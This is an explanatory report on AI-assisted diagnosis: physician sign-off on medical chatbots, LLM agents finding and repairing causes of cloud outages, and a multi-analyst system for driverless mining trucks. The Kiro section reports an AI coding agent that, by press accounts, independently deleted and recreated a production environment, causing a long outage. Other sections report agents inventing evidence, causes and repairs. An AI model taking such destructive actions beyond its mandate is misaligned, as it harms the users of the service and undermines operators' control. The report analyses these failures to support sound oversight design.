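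Another proposal is to concentrate physicians' time on uncertain cases. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, works this way, passing questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The approach needs a reliable measure of uncertainty. Decision2Care's confidence score separated right from wrong diagnoses fairly well, but Brodeur and colleagues found no association between AMIE's confidence and its accuracy. A clinic that reviewed only AMIE's least confident cases might therefore catch no more errors than one that chose cases at random. Brodeur and colleagues measured confidence by having a language model extract probabilities from AMIE's working notes, so a score designed for the purpose might do better.

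A clinic could instead select cases by danger. The physicians in the g-AMIE interviews said they would always verify certain red-flag symptoms themselves. This would help only with symptoms that appear in the transcript, and g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the red-flag questions, though clinicians aren't expected to ask all of them either.

The third reply is that the institution should share the responsibility. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposals that hospitals and regulators give clinicians clear, limited roles and that hospitals provide training and continuous monitoring. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary with requirements close to those for accountable oversight: knowledge of the system, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. According to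 the commentary, institutions should secure these at every stage, from buying a tool to retiring it.

The AMIE studies give this reply the most support, because several of the weaknesses were organizational. The g-AMIE reviewers received general instructions but no specific training in the task. In Boston, research staff had to email each transcript to the doctor, which partly explains why some arrived too late to be read. No individual doctor could have solved these problems. Sharing responsibility gives the hospital a reason to pay for training, time and audits, which might catch a missed symptom when shared responsibility alone would not.

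Price thinks regulators should eventually evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision. The g-AMIE results offer some support for this, since physicians' edits made its differentials worse about three times as often as they made them better. But that finding comes from 60 invented patients and covers only the differential. The same physicians also removed made-up details, added warnings, and declined to send the message in four cases. Removing physician sign-off on this evidence would be premature.

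### When sign-off is more than a formality

Sign-off protects patients only if the physician can independently read the raw conversation, which g-AMIE's cockpit allows. A summary would not be enough, as the missed abdominal pain shows. The physician also needs a way to contact the patient, because the transcript can show that nobody asked about vomiting but not what the patient would have answered.

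The physician must have the authority to refuse, and refusing must not be much harder than approving. Either choice takes one click in the cockpit, but in a clinic, someone has to conduct a consultation after a refusal. If the physician who refused always has to do it, a tired reviewer has a strong reason to approve. The endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon and colleagues' example faces the same imbalance, because she or he has to defend a decision in writing only when disagreeing with the tool.

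Whether a physician has enough time depends on how long a careful review takes. If a full text consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 40% less, each review needs 12 minutes, so a physician can do five an hour. A manager who schedules ten an hour allows only six minutes for each, and can no longer cite the g-AMIE results as evidence that the review works.

Finally, the clinic has to record the AI's draft, the version the physician approved, the physician's name, the time spent and the reason for any significant edit. Vedadi and colleagues could measure the effect of the edits only because they had kept both versions. But an unchanged draft doesn't show whether the physician checked it, so the clinic could occasionally add a simulated patient with a planted error to the queue and record whether the physician catches it.

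## Finding and undoing the causes of cloud outages

Physician sign-off can catch a mistake before the patient acts on it. Engineers who run large online services can also correct many mistakes afterwards, because they can often return a system to an earlier state. This strengthens the case for letting AI agents carry out repairs as well as look for causes, but the agents still often name the wrong cause, and some repairs, such as deletions, are hard to undo.

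### How one fault sets off alarms elsewhere

A large online service consists of many small programs called microservices, each with its own job, such as handling logins or payments. They run in containers, isolated packages of software that share host computers, and they call one another over a network. When one program slows down, the programs waiting for it slow down too, so the first alarm may come from a program that is working correctly.

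*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu et al., 2026) describes an example at a large cloud provider. An engineer received an alert that a service's front end, the part users see, had become slow. The number of active database sessions had fallen from 391 to 52, so the engineer blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The real fault was in another container, whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. Restarting that container restored every service, and the drop in database sessions was incidental. When a similar alert arrived six days later, the engineer checked processor use early and found the fault quickly.

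Engineers diagnose such faults with logs, metrics and traces. A log contains a program's time-stamped messages, such as "connection refused". A metric is a number measured at regular intervals, such as processor use. A trace records the path of one request through the system. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* that the tracing framework OpenTelemetry gives each request an identifier and records each step as a "span" with a start and end time. If a payment takes nine seconds and the span for the fraud check accounts for eight of them, the engineer can examine the fraud check next.

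Monitoring software turns these records into alerts. A common rule flags a metric that moves more than three standard deviations from its average. If processor use averages 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the software raises an alert above 35% or below 5%. For a metric that follows a bell curve, this happens by chance in about 0.27% of readings. A system that checks 1,000 such metrics every minute would therefore produce two or three false alarms a minute.

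A real fault adds dozens more alerts, and a ranked list shows the engineer which component to check first. Pointing an engineer to the right place can save hours. Huang and colleagues cite figures from Microsoft, where attaching the right troubleshooting guide to serious incidents cut the average time to contain them from about 18 hours to 13.

### From RCACopilot to general coding agents

Microsoft's RCACopilot, presented in 2024, was an early system that used a language model to help engineers with incident records. It also relied on procedures people had written for particular kinds of incident. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) points out that such designs make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model's reasoning.

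OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, let researchers compare systems on public data. It contains 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), an agent must find one or two causes within a 30-minute window and give the component, reason and starting time for each. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best early result was about 11%, even with RCA-Agent, which OpenRCA's developers built for the task.

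Results have since improved a great deal. Huang and colleagues compared RCA-Agent with Codex and Claude Code, two commercial general-purpose coding agents, on OpenRCA and a second benchmark, RCAEval. The table shows how often each agent's first answer was correct.

| Language model | General agent, OpenRCA | RCA-Agent, OpenRCA | General agent, RCAEval | RCA-Agent, RCAEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 1.9% |
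| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.9% | 26.4% | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.2% | 28.0% | 20.4% | 1.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that general agents now often outperform specialized ones, and *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports the same for simple agents compared with hand-built ones. The table supports a narrower claim, because RCA-Agent still did better on OpenRCA with two of the four models, and most of the general agents' lead comes from RCAEval, which RCA-Agent was not designed for. The RCAEval test was probably small, since each of its percentages matches a whole number of cases out of 54.

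The general agents mainly lacked knowledge of the particular system. In one OpenRCA case, the agent blamed a network-error counter because it showed the largest jump. An engineer familiar with the system would have known that this counter always fluctuates under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor in a container that was normally almost idle, so a modest rise in processor use there meant more.

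Huang and colleagues' own system, OpsHarness, provides a general agent with notes and tools drawn from the agent's earlier successes and failures. Average accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. The system tests each new lesson in isolation before adding it, much as the INTERNIST-1 group reran old cases after changing its knowledge base. Each accepted lesson creates a new version, so an operator who keeps the old versions can return to one if a lesson proves harmful.

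### 48,000 diagnoses by six open models

Riddell and colleagues turned the raw records into alerts beforehand so that they could study the models' reasoning separately from their skill at handling data. They also mapped each system, showing which programs call each other and which computers they run on. The models then had to produce three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, the path the fault took and a written justification.

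The researchers ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses, which took 228 days of computing time. They tested six openly available models, ranging from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to Command R+, with 104 billion. The failures came from two test systems: MicroSS, with 24 components and five types of fault, and Online Boutique, with 60 components and 15 types. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, the most accurate model overall. A hypothesis counted as correct only if it named both the right component and the right type of fault.

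| How the model worked | MicroSS: first / top three | Online Boutique: first / top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in one pass, with all the information | 31% / 36% | 1.9% / 7.4% |
| Alternated between reasoning and looking things up | 29% / 35% | 3.5% / 8.8% |
| Made a plan, then carried it out | 24% / 30% | 2.4% / 6.1% |
| Random guessing | 2% / 6% | 0.1% / 0.4% |

Working as an agent made little difference to this model's performance and worsened that of some smaller models. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 failed to complete 87.3% of its plan-based runs, usually because it got stuck in loops.

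Looking things up helped the models describe paths that exist. With Llama 3.3 on Online Boutique, at least one of the three hypotheses contained a valid path in 73% of runs, but a correct hypothesis appeared in only 1.7%. A path counts as valid if its components are really connected, whether or not the fault travelled that way. The diagnosis can therefore be wrong even when every link is real, as with DeepRare's references.

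The researchers also removed one source of information at a time, as Bao and colleagues did with Decision2Care. Without metrics, the models were typically 7 to 15 percentage points worse at locating the fault. Without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at naming its type. Removing traces often improved the diagnosis, apparently because the many trace alerts obscured rarer and more useful signs.

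### Sixteen reasoning failures, and why anchoring stands out

Riddell and colleagues read 170 of the models' outputs and identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; putting a cause after its effect; claiming an unsupported causal link; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |
| Diagnosis of computer systems | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reported a problem; blaming one copy of a program without evidence specific to it; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
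| Procedure | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; miscalculating |

The researchers then used GPT-5 to look for these failures in 3,073 runs, and it found between four and six per run on average. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these runs, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.92), although 30 is a small sample for 16 categories.

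Four failures most clearly predicted a wrong answer: anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence and keeping a contradicted belief. When any one of them was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative decrease of at least 45%.

GPT-5 recorded anchoring when a model could have explored but went straight to a definite cause, with fewer than two reasonable alternatives. The engineer at the cloud provider did roughly the same with the database. In July 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* found that the OpenRCA agent still tended to choose the first anomaly it found and often didn't examine all the files.

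Anchoring may not explain the wrong answers, for three reasons. First, a difficult failure may cause both the anchoring and the error. Second, a run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, so a model that considered few alternatives had fewer chances to succeed. Third, the instructions for GPT-5, the judge, refer to the true cause as "context only", so it apparently had the information to identify wrong answers. As in the ClinTraj study, this may have made its judgments harsher.

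Riddell and colleagues recommend making models consider several hypotheses early on, as MAI-DxO does with Dr. Challenger. The models they tested are much weaker than today's best, so their accuracy figures are out of date. However, a system for driverless mining trucks has since built on their findings about reasoning.

### A cause that came after its effect

Riddell and colleagues' instructions to GPT-5 include a short example of a timing error. Alerts show abnormal memory and disk use from 12:15. A log entry records that a background save, in which a database copies its contents to disk, started at 12:20. The model names the save as the cause of the abnormal use, even though the save started five minutes later.

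The log entry is real, and a background save does use memory and disk. The explanation fails only because the save began five minutes too late to have caused the fault. An engineer who accepted the explanation might cancel the save, which would leave the fault in place and the database without a fresh copy.

A simple program can catch this error by comparing the time of the proposed cause with the time of its earliest effect. Riddell and colleagues recommend running such checks before a tool ranks its hypotheses. The checks are reliable only if the recorded times are accurate. If the database's clock was six minutes fast, the save actually began at 12:14 and the model could be right.

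### Invented causes that score well

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave language models written incident reports instead of logs and metrics. They collected 950 public reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed any sentence that revealed the cause or the repair. The models received each report's title and a short summary, and had to propose a cause and a repair.

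The researchers checked 375 of the proposed causes by hand, covering three models and 125 incidents. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and seven of those matched the real cause precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained reasoning errors. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 cases.

One report describes how customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace couldn't attach files to support requests for five and a half hours on July 18, 2022. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model attributed the incident to a failure in file uploading, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This plausible explanation mostly repeats the symptom and adds a guess about the cause.

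The guess still scored well on automatic measures of text similarity. Some of these count the words it shares with the real explanation, and both texts mention file uploads and users. Many explanations also take the form "A failed because of B", so a model can copy A from the summary and earn much of the score even if it gets B wrong.

BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words rather than their spelling, has the same weakness. GPT-4.1's first answers averaged between 80 and 82 out of 100 on all five sources, but only 34 of the 125 causes checked by hand (27%) were correct. Ministral-8B, one of the weakest models, scored between 77 and 79. A developer who relied on these scores could easily mistake a fluent guess for a correct diagnosis. OpenRCA avoids this problem by requiring each answer to give a component, a reason and a time, which a program can check against the right answer.

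The task was hard, and perhaps impossible in some cases. Nothing in the summary of the file-upload incident points to a load balancer, so even an expert could only have guessed. The best response would have been to say that the report didn't contain enough information and suggest what to check. A benchmark could give models credit for this kind of answer.

The models did no better at proposing repairs. Only 25.9% were correct, and 177 of the 278 wrong ones contained invented facts. An engineer may waste half an hour on an invented cause, but an agent that carries out an invented repair can make the outage worse.

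### Undoing a change and undoing a deletion

On April 27, 2022, a configuration change disrupted the way Gmail handled traffic, and some customers' email arrived late. According to the report in CloudIR-Bench, Google's engineers rolled back the change and restored service within 65 minutes. A rollback is possible when someone has kept the earlier settings. It can also test the diagnosis, because if an outage ends as soon as engineers reverse a change, that change probably caused it.

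Google also planned to introduce future changes in stages instead of everywhere at once. In a staged release, engineers first apply a change to a small share of servers or users and compare them with the rest, which makes a fault easier to recognize. If a faulty change reaches 1% of 10 million users before anyone notices, it affects 100,000 people rather than all 10 million.

Not every repair is as easy to reverse as a change of settings.

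| Repair | How to undo it | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | Restore the old value | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Install a new version of a program | Reinstall the old version | Data that only the new version can read |
| Restart a container | No undo | Anything held only in memory, including clues to the fault |
| Delete a database or server environment | Rebuild it and restore a backup | Everything since the last backup, and hours of service |

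Even the Gmail rollback did not undo everything. During the outage, Google's systems had rejected some incoming email and signaled the senders' systems to retry. Most of those messages could still arrive later, but only if the senders' systems resent them.

### STRATUS: undo a failed repair and try again

STRATUS, a 2025 system of several cooperating agents, applies rollback to its own repairs. If a repair makes matters worse, STRATUS undoes it and tries another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) calls this safety rule "transactional no-regression". A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do, and "no regression" means that a repair must not leave the system worse than before.

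Suppose that 8% of an online shop's payments are failing. An agent suspects that the database accepts too few connections, so it raises the limit. When failures increase to 15%, the agent restores the old limit, and failures return to 8%. It then rolls back yesterday's software release. Failures fall to almost zero, and the agent keeps the rollback in place.

The rule limits lasting damage, but harm can still occur during the attempted repair. If the shop handles 1,000 payments a minute and the first repair stays in place for five minutes, another 350 payments fail, and restoring the old limit doesn't bring those customers back.

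A rule of this kind also depends on three assumptions. Every action the agent can take must have an undo that works, which excludes most deletions. The measure of the system's health must capture the harm that matters. Switching off the payment page, for example, would reduce failed payments to zero, which would count as a repair under a rule based only on failed payments. Finally, nobody else can be changing the same part of the system. If an engineer adjusts the database while the agent is working, the agent may attribute the engineer's improvement to its own repair, or erase it when restoring the earlier state.

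When these assumptions hold, an agent can recover from a wrong first hypothesis by working down its list. But this helps only if the list includes the right cause. In Riddell and colleagues' one-pass test on MicroSS, Qwen 3's second and third hypotheses added only five percentage points.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* lists rollback of agents' actions among several recommended practices, and notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from code collections and test systems. Test systems don't reproduce pressure from customers or other changes made by colleagues. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests repair agents on failures in live systems, is closer to real operations.

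### Who may read, propose and act

Engineers can also restrict what an agent can do. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a research design that separates reading, proposing and acting. A diagnosis agent can look at the system but can't change it. A planning agent proposes a repair using only seven permitted kinds of action. A small conventional program then checks that the repair stays within its allowed area and doesn't conflict with other work. If the program rejects the repair, it reports which rule was broken, and the planner gets up to three attempts. A third agent approves or rejects any repair that passes, and gives reasons.

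The safety of this design depends on the list of actions and the checking program rather than the agents' judgment. A planner can't delete a database if deletion isn't on the list. Telling the planner which rule it broke also makes sense, because rejection without reasons achieved almost nothing in the ClinTraj study. But the program checks only whether a repair is permitted, and a permitted repair may address the wrong cause. The final reviewer is another AI agent, which may share the planner's mistaken diagnosis and can't be held accountable for the result. For accountable oversight, a named engineer would have to approve the riskier repairs or be able to stop them.

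That engineer also needs a record of what the agent did. Kohl and colleagues, from BMW and Amazon Web Services (AWS), use traces for this. A trace can show each time an agent consulted its memory, called a language model or used a tool, just as it shows each step of a customer's payment. A reviewer can then see which logs the agent read before it concluded that the database was at fault, although the trace doesn't show why the model drew that conclusion.

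Kohl and colleagues also use traces in automated tests. To make a test repeatable, they replace the language model with a stand-in that always returns the same answers, and check the steps in the trace. An operations team could use this method to check that every deletion in a trace comes after an approval. If the test failed, the team's release software would block the new version of the agent.

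### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS had a 13-hour outage in a service that customers use to examine their costs. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* summarizes a Financial Times investigation that linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon disputes that the AI was to blame.

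| | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes on its own, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An "extremely limited event" in one service in parts of mainland China |
| Why it happened | Engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention | User error: the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
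| Role of AI | At least the second recent outage to involve Amazon's AI tools | A coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could cause the same problem |

Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* identifies the affected service as AWS Cost Explorer and says that storage, computing and databases were unaffected. *Amazon’s AI coding assistant ‘not responsible’ for 13-hour AWS outage* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who blamed "misconfigured access controls". Amazon also says that the other disruption didn't affect any AWS service that customers use.

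The two accounts are largely compatible. In the statements these outlets quote, Amazon disputes the blame but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. But employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools often had the same permissions as the people using them, and in both incidents the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

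Kiro's choice of a drastic repair and the permissions that let it proceed therefore both seem to have caused the outage, and removing either would probably have prevented it. Riddell and colleagues' test assumes a single fault for each failure, so it could not record this combination. The permissions are easier to fix, because Amazon can require a second approval immediately but can't guarantee that a language model will never again choose to delete something.

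Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To show that they aren't, it would have to compare the rates of harmful changes made with and without the tools, for tasks of similar difficulty. Even at equal rates, an agent's mistakes could do more harm if they were more often irreversible.

According to ITC.ua's *ИИ-бот на день "положил" облако Amazon*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, Amazon responded to the December outage with mandatory peer review and staff training. Peer review restores the missing approval, but it will stop a needless deletion only if the reviewer can see exactly what the agent is about to delete, whether a working copy exists and how long it would take to restore.

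## Ranking the causes of failures in driverless mining trucks

Engineers can't undo a truck rolling over on a ramp the way they can usually rebuild a deleted server environment. When they investigate such a failure, they often have only a few lines of text and one recording of the drive. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks the possible causes. It was built with Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless trucks at mines and quarries. The system also points to the code that may be at fault, but engineers make any repair.

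### A short ticket and gigabytes of recordings

Volvo's autonomous trucks moved almost 700,000 tonnes of rock in more than 11,000 trips at a mine in Sweden, according to International Mining's *Volvo Autonomous Solutions & Boliden complete dam construction milestone with autonomous transport* (2026). Such trucks have no driver on board to notice odd behavior or brake, but people still work near them. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks in Western Australia that stopped, as designed, when they lost their wireless connection. When two operators went to recover the trucks and tried to board, the trucks drove forward.

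A company that runs driverless mining trucks needs a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are under control. Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) bases this argument on an analysis of the hazards at the site. An unexplained failure weakens the argument because the cause may be a hazard that the analysis missed. NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) summarizes the rules in New South Wales, Australia, where mines must report any loss of control of an autonomous earthmoving machine and review their safety controls after a reportable incident.

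In a typical ticket, the reporter writes only that a truck stopped unexpectedly or failed to change state. Reporters often write the ticket after the truck has stopped, so the time they give can be several minutes late, but searching the logs requires knowing the time of the fault to within a few seconds. Some reporters add a theory about the cause, which may be valuable or wrong. The recording combines sensor signals, state changes and text logs, and a few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of data. Volvo's engineers can't query the system while it is failing or look up thousands of similar cases, as engineers investigating a cloud outage can.

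In early experiments, a single agent struggled with incorrect times, adopted the theories of the people who reported the failures, and settled on the first plausible cause. Riddell and colleagues had found the same anchoring in cloud diagnosis.

### From the ticket to a timeline

A language model first writes a neutral description of the symptoms in the ticket and stores any suspected cause separately. For example, if a ticket read "braked hard at the gate around 14:10, probably a dirty sensor", the shared description would keep the hard braking and leave out the suspected dirty sensor.

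The next step corrects the time of the failure. Ordinary code searches the logs for possible errors, and an agent uses the results to find the last moment of normal operation and the first error. Code then uses statistical tests and fixed rules to pick out unusual signals and events around those moments. A language model condenses these into two files, one with a snapshot of every subsystem at both moments and the other with a timeline of messages, state changes and anomalies.

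The timeline separates measurements from interpretations. An analyst can add a connection that the extraction missed, but the system tags the entry as inferred. It also tags warnings that engineers know to be harmless.

In an earlier prototype, each analyst searched the recording separately, at a median cost of about $21 per incident. The current system searches it once for all of them and costs $8.69.

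### Analysts with different methods

Up to five language-model analysts then work on the incident in parallel, each in a separate session, unlike the simulated doctors in MAI-DxO, who debate each case. Every analyst receives the neutral description, the snapshot and the timeline, and can look up more in the logs and code.

| Analyst | Method |
|---|---|
| Structured | Builds a fault tree, which starts from the failure and branches down through the combinations of events that could have produced it |
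| Creative | Uses "5 Whys", which asks why something happened, then why that happened, and so on; also compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't |
| Code | Traces messages and function calls from the observed behavior back to the software that produced it |
| Regression | Searches recent code changes for one that introduced the fault, and abstains if it finds no evidence of one |
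| Seed evaluator | Tests the reporter's theory, if there is one, by looking for evidence for and against it |

Some safety specialists think poorly of "5 Whys". Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, points out that its popularity in healthcare doesn't come from evidence that it works. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) advises against using it as a main technique for incidents in complex systems. A driverless truck is a complex system, but 5 Whys is only one of several techniques used here.

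Each analyst fills in the same form, giving a causal claim that evidence could refute, the evidence for and against it, and the suspected code. An analyst who finds no contrary evidence has to say so. This requirement addresses a weakness that *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) found in an agent that could call up observations supporting a suspected cause. When the suspected cause was wrong, the agent kept it after 83% of those calls.

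### Why the analysts don't score themselves

After the analysts finish, code flags hypotheses that may describe the same mechanism, and a coordinating agent merges them. A separate assessor, also a language model, rates the merged hypotheses on five qualities, including how specific the mechanism is and whether it fits the recorded positions and times. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the number of analysts that reached each hypothesis.

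Language models tend to overrate their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated the chance that attempts at 100 coding tasks would succeed or had succeeded. For attempts that failed, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher. When models reviewed finished attempts, that share was 72% in an ordinary review and 45% when they were told to act as adversaries. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that one reason for overconfidence is that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to.

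Using a separate assessor that has no hypothesis of its own reduces bias. Some bias may remain because the assessor runs on the same model as the analysts, Claude Sonnet 5, and models can favor text they have written themselves.

### The test on 12 past incidents

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 solved incidents, chosen for variety. For each incident, they gave it the software as it stood just before the fix and withheld everything later. They compared the system with a single agent that used the same model, tools and background files but read the whole ticket, including any theory it contained.

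| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty module in the top three hypotheses | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the top three | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty function in the top three | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the first hypothesis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Both costs are negligible compared with the cost of an engineer's time. But the extra spending makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from the additional computing rather than the division of labor.

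### A theory that misled, and a theory worth keeping

Six of the 12 tickets included the reporter's theory of the cause. In one, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop-off. In some repeat runs, it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen the speed briefly exceed the limit and blamed a lack of hysteresis in the speed control, meaning a margin that keeps a system from switching back and forth around a threshold.

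The reporter identified the right mechanism but blamed the wrong component. The truck's software searches for terrain it can't drive on only below a certain speed. The truck briefly exceeded that speed, which switched off the search and hid the edge. The engineers fixed this by adding hysteresis to the speed cutoff. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter in treating the stop as a braking problem, and none named the right code. The structured analyst, which had not seen the reporter's theory, linked the excess speed to the interrupted search. It could do this only because the neutral description included the excess speed but left out the reporter's explanation.

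In another incident, discarding the theory would have been a mistake. The seed evaluator was the only analyst to produce the hypothesis that both experts later rated fully correct. The single agent, which had also read the theory, found the right file but not the right function.

A wrong theory can also be a useful starting point. One truck stopped while tipping out its load because its trailer was leaning too far, but finished the job after a remote restart with the trailer at the same angle. The reporter suspected that the choice of unloading place had caused the stop. While refuting this, the seed evaluator found that the restart had created a new safety check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out. Three analysts who hadn't seen the theory found the same defect.

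Forensic laboratories use a similar separation. CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019) describes a model in which a case manager knows the full context and examiners receive only what their task requires. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that biasing information can change analysts' decisions. The separation is easier with software because a new session starts without the theory, which an engineer can't forget after reading the ticket.

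The case for isolating the theory is good but rests on very few incidents. Only the ramp case clearly shows a reporter misleading the single agent. Isolation also depends on a language model to recognize a theory. If the reporter writes "the speed control overshot" as though it were an observation, the claim may reach every analyst. Still, isolation adds only one agent run on tickets that include a theory, and it preserves what the reporter knows.

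### How much is agreement worth?

The ranking formula treats agreement among analysts as corroboration, but how strongly agreement supports a cause depends on whether the analysts' errors are independent. In an invented example, a suspected cause starts with a probability of 10%. An analyst names it 60% of the time when it is the true cause and 20% of the time when it isn't, so one analyst's support triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. Support from three independent analysts multiplies the odds by 27 and raises the probability to 75%. If the second and third analysts always repeat the first one's answer, the probability stays at 25%.

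Copies of one model can come close to that last case. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities many times. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. At that level, 30 answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and by the same formula three are worth 1.07. Volvo's analysts should do better because they use different methods and can look up evidence, but nobody has measured how much better.

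Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Using different models would help only partly. In one collection examined in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.

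Volvo's analysts also share a timeline and background files. If the extraction misses the cause, several analysts may agree on the same wrong one.

Two or more analysts had proposed eight of the nine hypotheses that an engineer checking the list in order would have accepted first. Seegers and colleagues don't report how many rejected hypotheses also had several contributors, so this doesn't establish that counting agreement improves the ranking. By one expert's ratings, the ranking did moderately well, placing a correct hypothesis first in 7 of 9 solved cases, compared with 4.7 expected from random order, but it did no better than chance by the other expert's ratings.

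Counting agreement can also lower the rank of a correct hypothesis that few analysts found. The system ranked the correct explanation of the ramp incident third and the seed evaluator's fully correct hypothesis second, and only one analyst had found each. It might be better to show the number of analysts beside each hypothesis and leave it out of the score. An engineer could then see that a lower-ranked hypothesis had one supporter and strong evidence.

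### Two experts and two counts of correct explanations

Two engineers from the driving software team compared the system's top three hypotheses with the known fix for each incident. A hypothesis counted as correct if it scored at least 4 out of 5, which meant it identified the defect even if its account of the mechanism was incomplete. One engineer judged at least one hypothesis correct in nine incidents, and the other did so in four.

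The stricter expert accepted nothing the other had rejected, and gave scores 0.47 points lower on average. For the truck that finished unloading after a restart, one expert gave the leading hypothesis a 4 and the other gave it a 3. A score of 3 means the hypothesis named a contributing factor or the right subsystem, but not the defect. With only one of these experts, the study could have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%.

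Two language models rated the same hypotheses and showed the same disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5, which had written the hypotheses, accepted a hypothesis in nine cases, and the other model did so in five.

A third expert could settle the matter only if the team first agreed on what an explanation is for. An engineer writing a fix mainly needs to know the defect. The people maintaining the safety case also need to know the mechanism, because they have to judge when the failure could happen again.

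### The right file with the wrong explanation

In three of the 12 cases, the system named a file or module that the fix had changed, but both experts rejected its explanations. These aren't necessarily grounding failures, because a hypothesis can be grounded in the evidence and still be wrong. The experts saw only the statement and the suspected code, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the analysts misreported the evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

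*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes a clearer grounding failure, in which agents named the right component and cause without collecting the evidence for them. A reviewer cannot tell such a diagnosis from a lucky guess.

Locating a fault is often easier than explaining it. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, an agent that had found the faulty component named the type of failure correctly in only 55.7% of runs with one set of tools and 45.9% with another. The explanation matters because a repair can work for the wrong reason. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that scientific agents could restore a system's behavior without identifying what had gone wrong. If an engineer changes the right file based on a wrong explanation, a truck may pass its next test and fail again on a steeper ramp.

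File matching can also miss a good explanation. In one incident, the fix changed 17 files and the system named none of them, yet both experts accepted its first hypothesis.

### Why 12 incidents can't show which design choice helped

At the file level, the two approaches had different results in only four cases. The several analysts succeeded in three of them and the single agent in one. Four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. The experts didn't rate the single agent's explanations, so the comparison covers only how well each approach located the fault.

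Even a larger difference could have several causes, because the approaches also differed in their instructions, their forms and whether the theory was hidden. Using several analysts also cost a median of 8.5 times as much per case. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents generally matched or beat groups when both could do the same amount of reasoning. They expect groups to become competitive when one agent can't make good use of long or noisy material, a description that fits truck recordings fairly well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the wider question as still under debate.

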